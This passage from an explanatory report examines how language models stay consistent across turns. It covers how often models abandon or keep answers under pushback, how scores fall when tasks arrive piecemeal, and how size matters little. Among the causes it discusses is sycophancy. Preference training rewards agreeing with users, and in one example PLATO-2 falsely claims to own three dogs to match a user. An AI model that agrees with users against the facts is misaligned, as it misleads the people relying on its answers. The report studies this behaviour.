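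Steadiness is only useful if the answer is right. When Phi-4 was wrong, it kept the same wrong answer at least 75% of the time, and GPT-4o did so at least 71% of the time. The DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems. Ideally, an assistant would yield only when it was probably wrong, but the reasoning models' stated confidence was a poor guide to when that was the case. In the study of nine models, Li and colleagues found that this confidence separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

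Longer reasoning may also contain contradictions. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave models a version of the marshmallow test, in which they could take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one. When models gave in, 0.43% of the explanations that used words such as "because" and "however" least contained contradictions, compared with 1.89% of those that used them most. The correlation was very weak, at 0.04. The program that checked for contradictions also flagged any explanation with phrases in favour of both waiting and eating, though the model may just have been weighing its options.

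### Tasks spread over several turns

Being larger does little to protect a model when a user reveals a task bit by bit. In their main experiment, Laban and colleagues split tasks into pieces. A simulated user might first ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then mention in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. They compared the results with those for the same task given in a single message.

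They separated what a model can do from how reliably it does it. For ten runs of one task,

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Average scores fell by 39% when the task was spread over several messages. Aptitude fell by 16%, but unreliability more than doubled. The gap between good and bad runs was about 50 points on a 100-point scale and was similar for all the models. The models kept 95% of their original score when the same pieces were put into one message, so splitting the task had lost little information.

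Three pairs of models, each pair from a single family, allow a rough comparison by size. The table shows how much of its single-message score each model kept.

| Family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and 3.3 (70 billion) | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 56.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 65.8% | 64.5% |

The larger versions lost about the same proportion as the smaller ones. They could still be better overall, since the larger Llama averaged 42 points on the split tasks and the smaller one 25. Reasoning models did no better than others at limiting the loss. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may differ today.

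Like the persona studies, this experiment does not count contradictions. A model can fail the task without contradicting itself if its first reply contains a wrong assumption and all its later replies are consistent with it.

### What makes models inconsistent, and would size help?

One cause of self-contradiction is a conversation too long for the model to use fully. Adding parameters does not lengthen the context window, and a model can also neglect text inside it. Laban and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between. But length alone explains little of the recent evidence. Two messages were enough to make GPT-4o unreliable. In the coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found that the change of persona was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow as the session continued.

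Training to please users is another cause. Developers often train assistants on people's judgments of which reply is better, and people tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs, according to research that Li and colleagues cite in their study of reasoning models. A larger model trained on the same judgments is also rewarded for agreeing, and might learn to do so better. The pushback results are consistent with this, since they differ widely between models but don't improve steadily with size.

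Models can learn to be agreeable without such judgments. In one example from the study with history questions, PLATO-2 tells a user that it does not have a dog, then replies "I have three dogs too" when the user mentions having three. It had learned from human conversations, where people often look for common ground.

The third cause is that models rely on their own earlier mistakes. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had all the information, then built on that answer when more arrived. The size of this effect can be estimated from an experiment in which the simulated user repeated every piece of the task in a single message at the end of a split conversation. The model then had the same information as when it received everything at the start, but the earlier conversation remained in its context.

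| Model | All pieces together at the start | All pieces repeated at the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 66.5 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 76.6 | 14.3 |

The larger model lost slightly less, but two models are too few to establish a trend. For both, much of the loss remained even after the user restated the whole task. Starting a new conversation with all the information in one message would avoid it.
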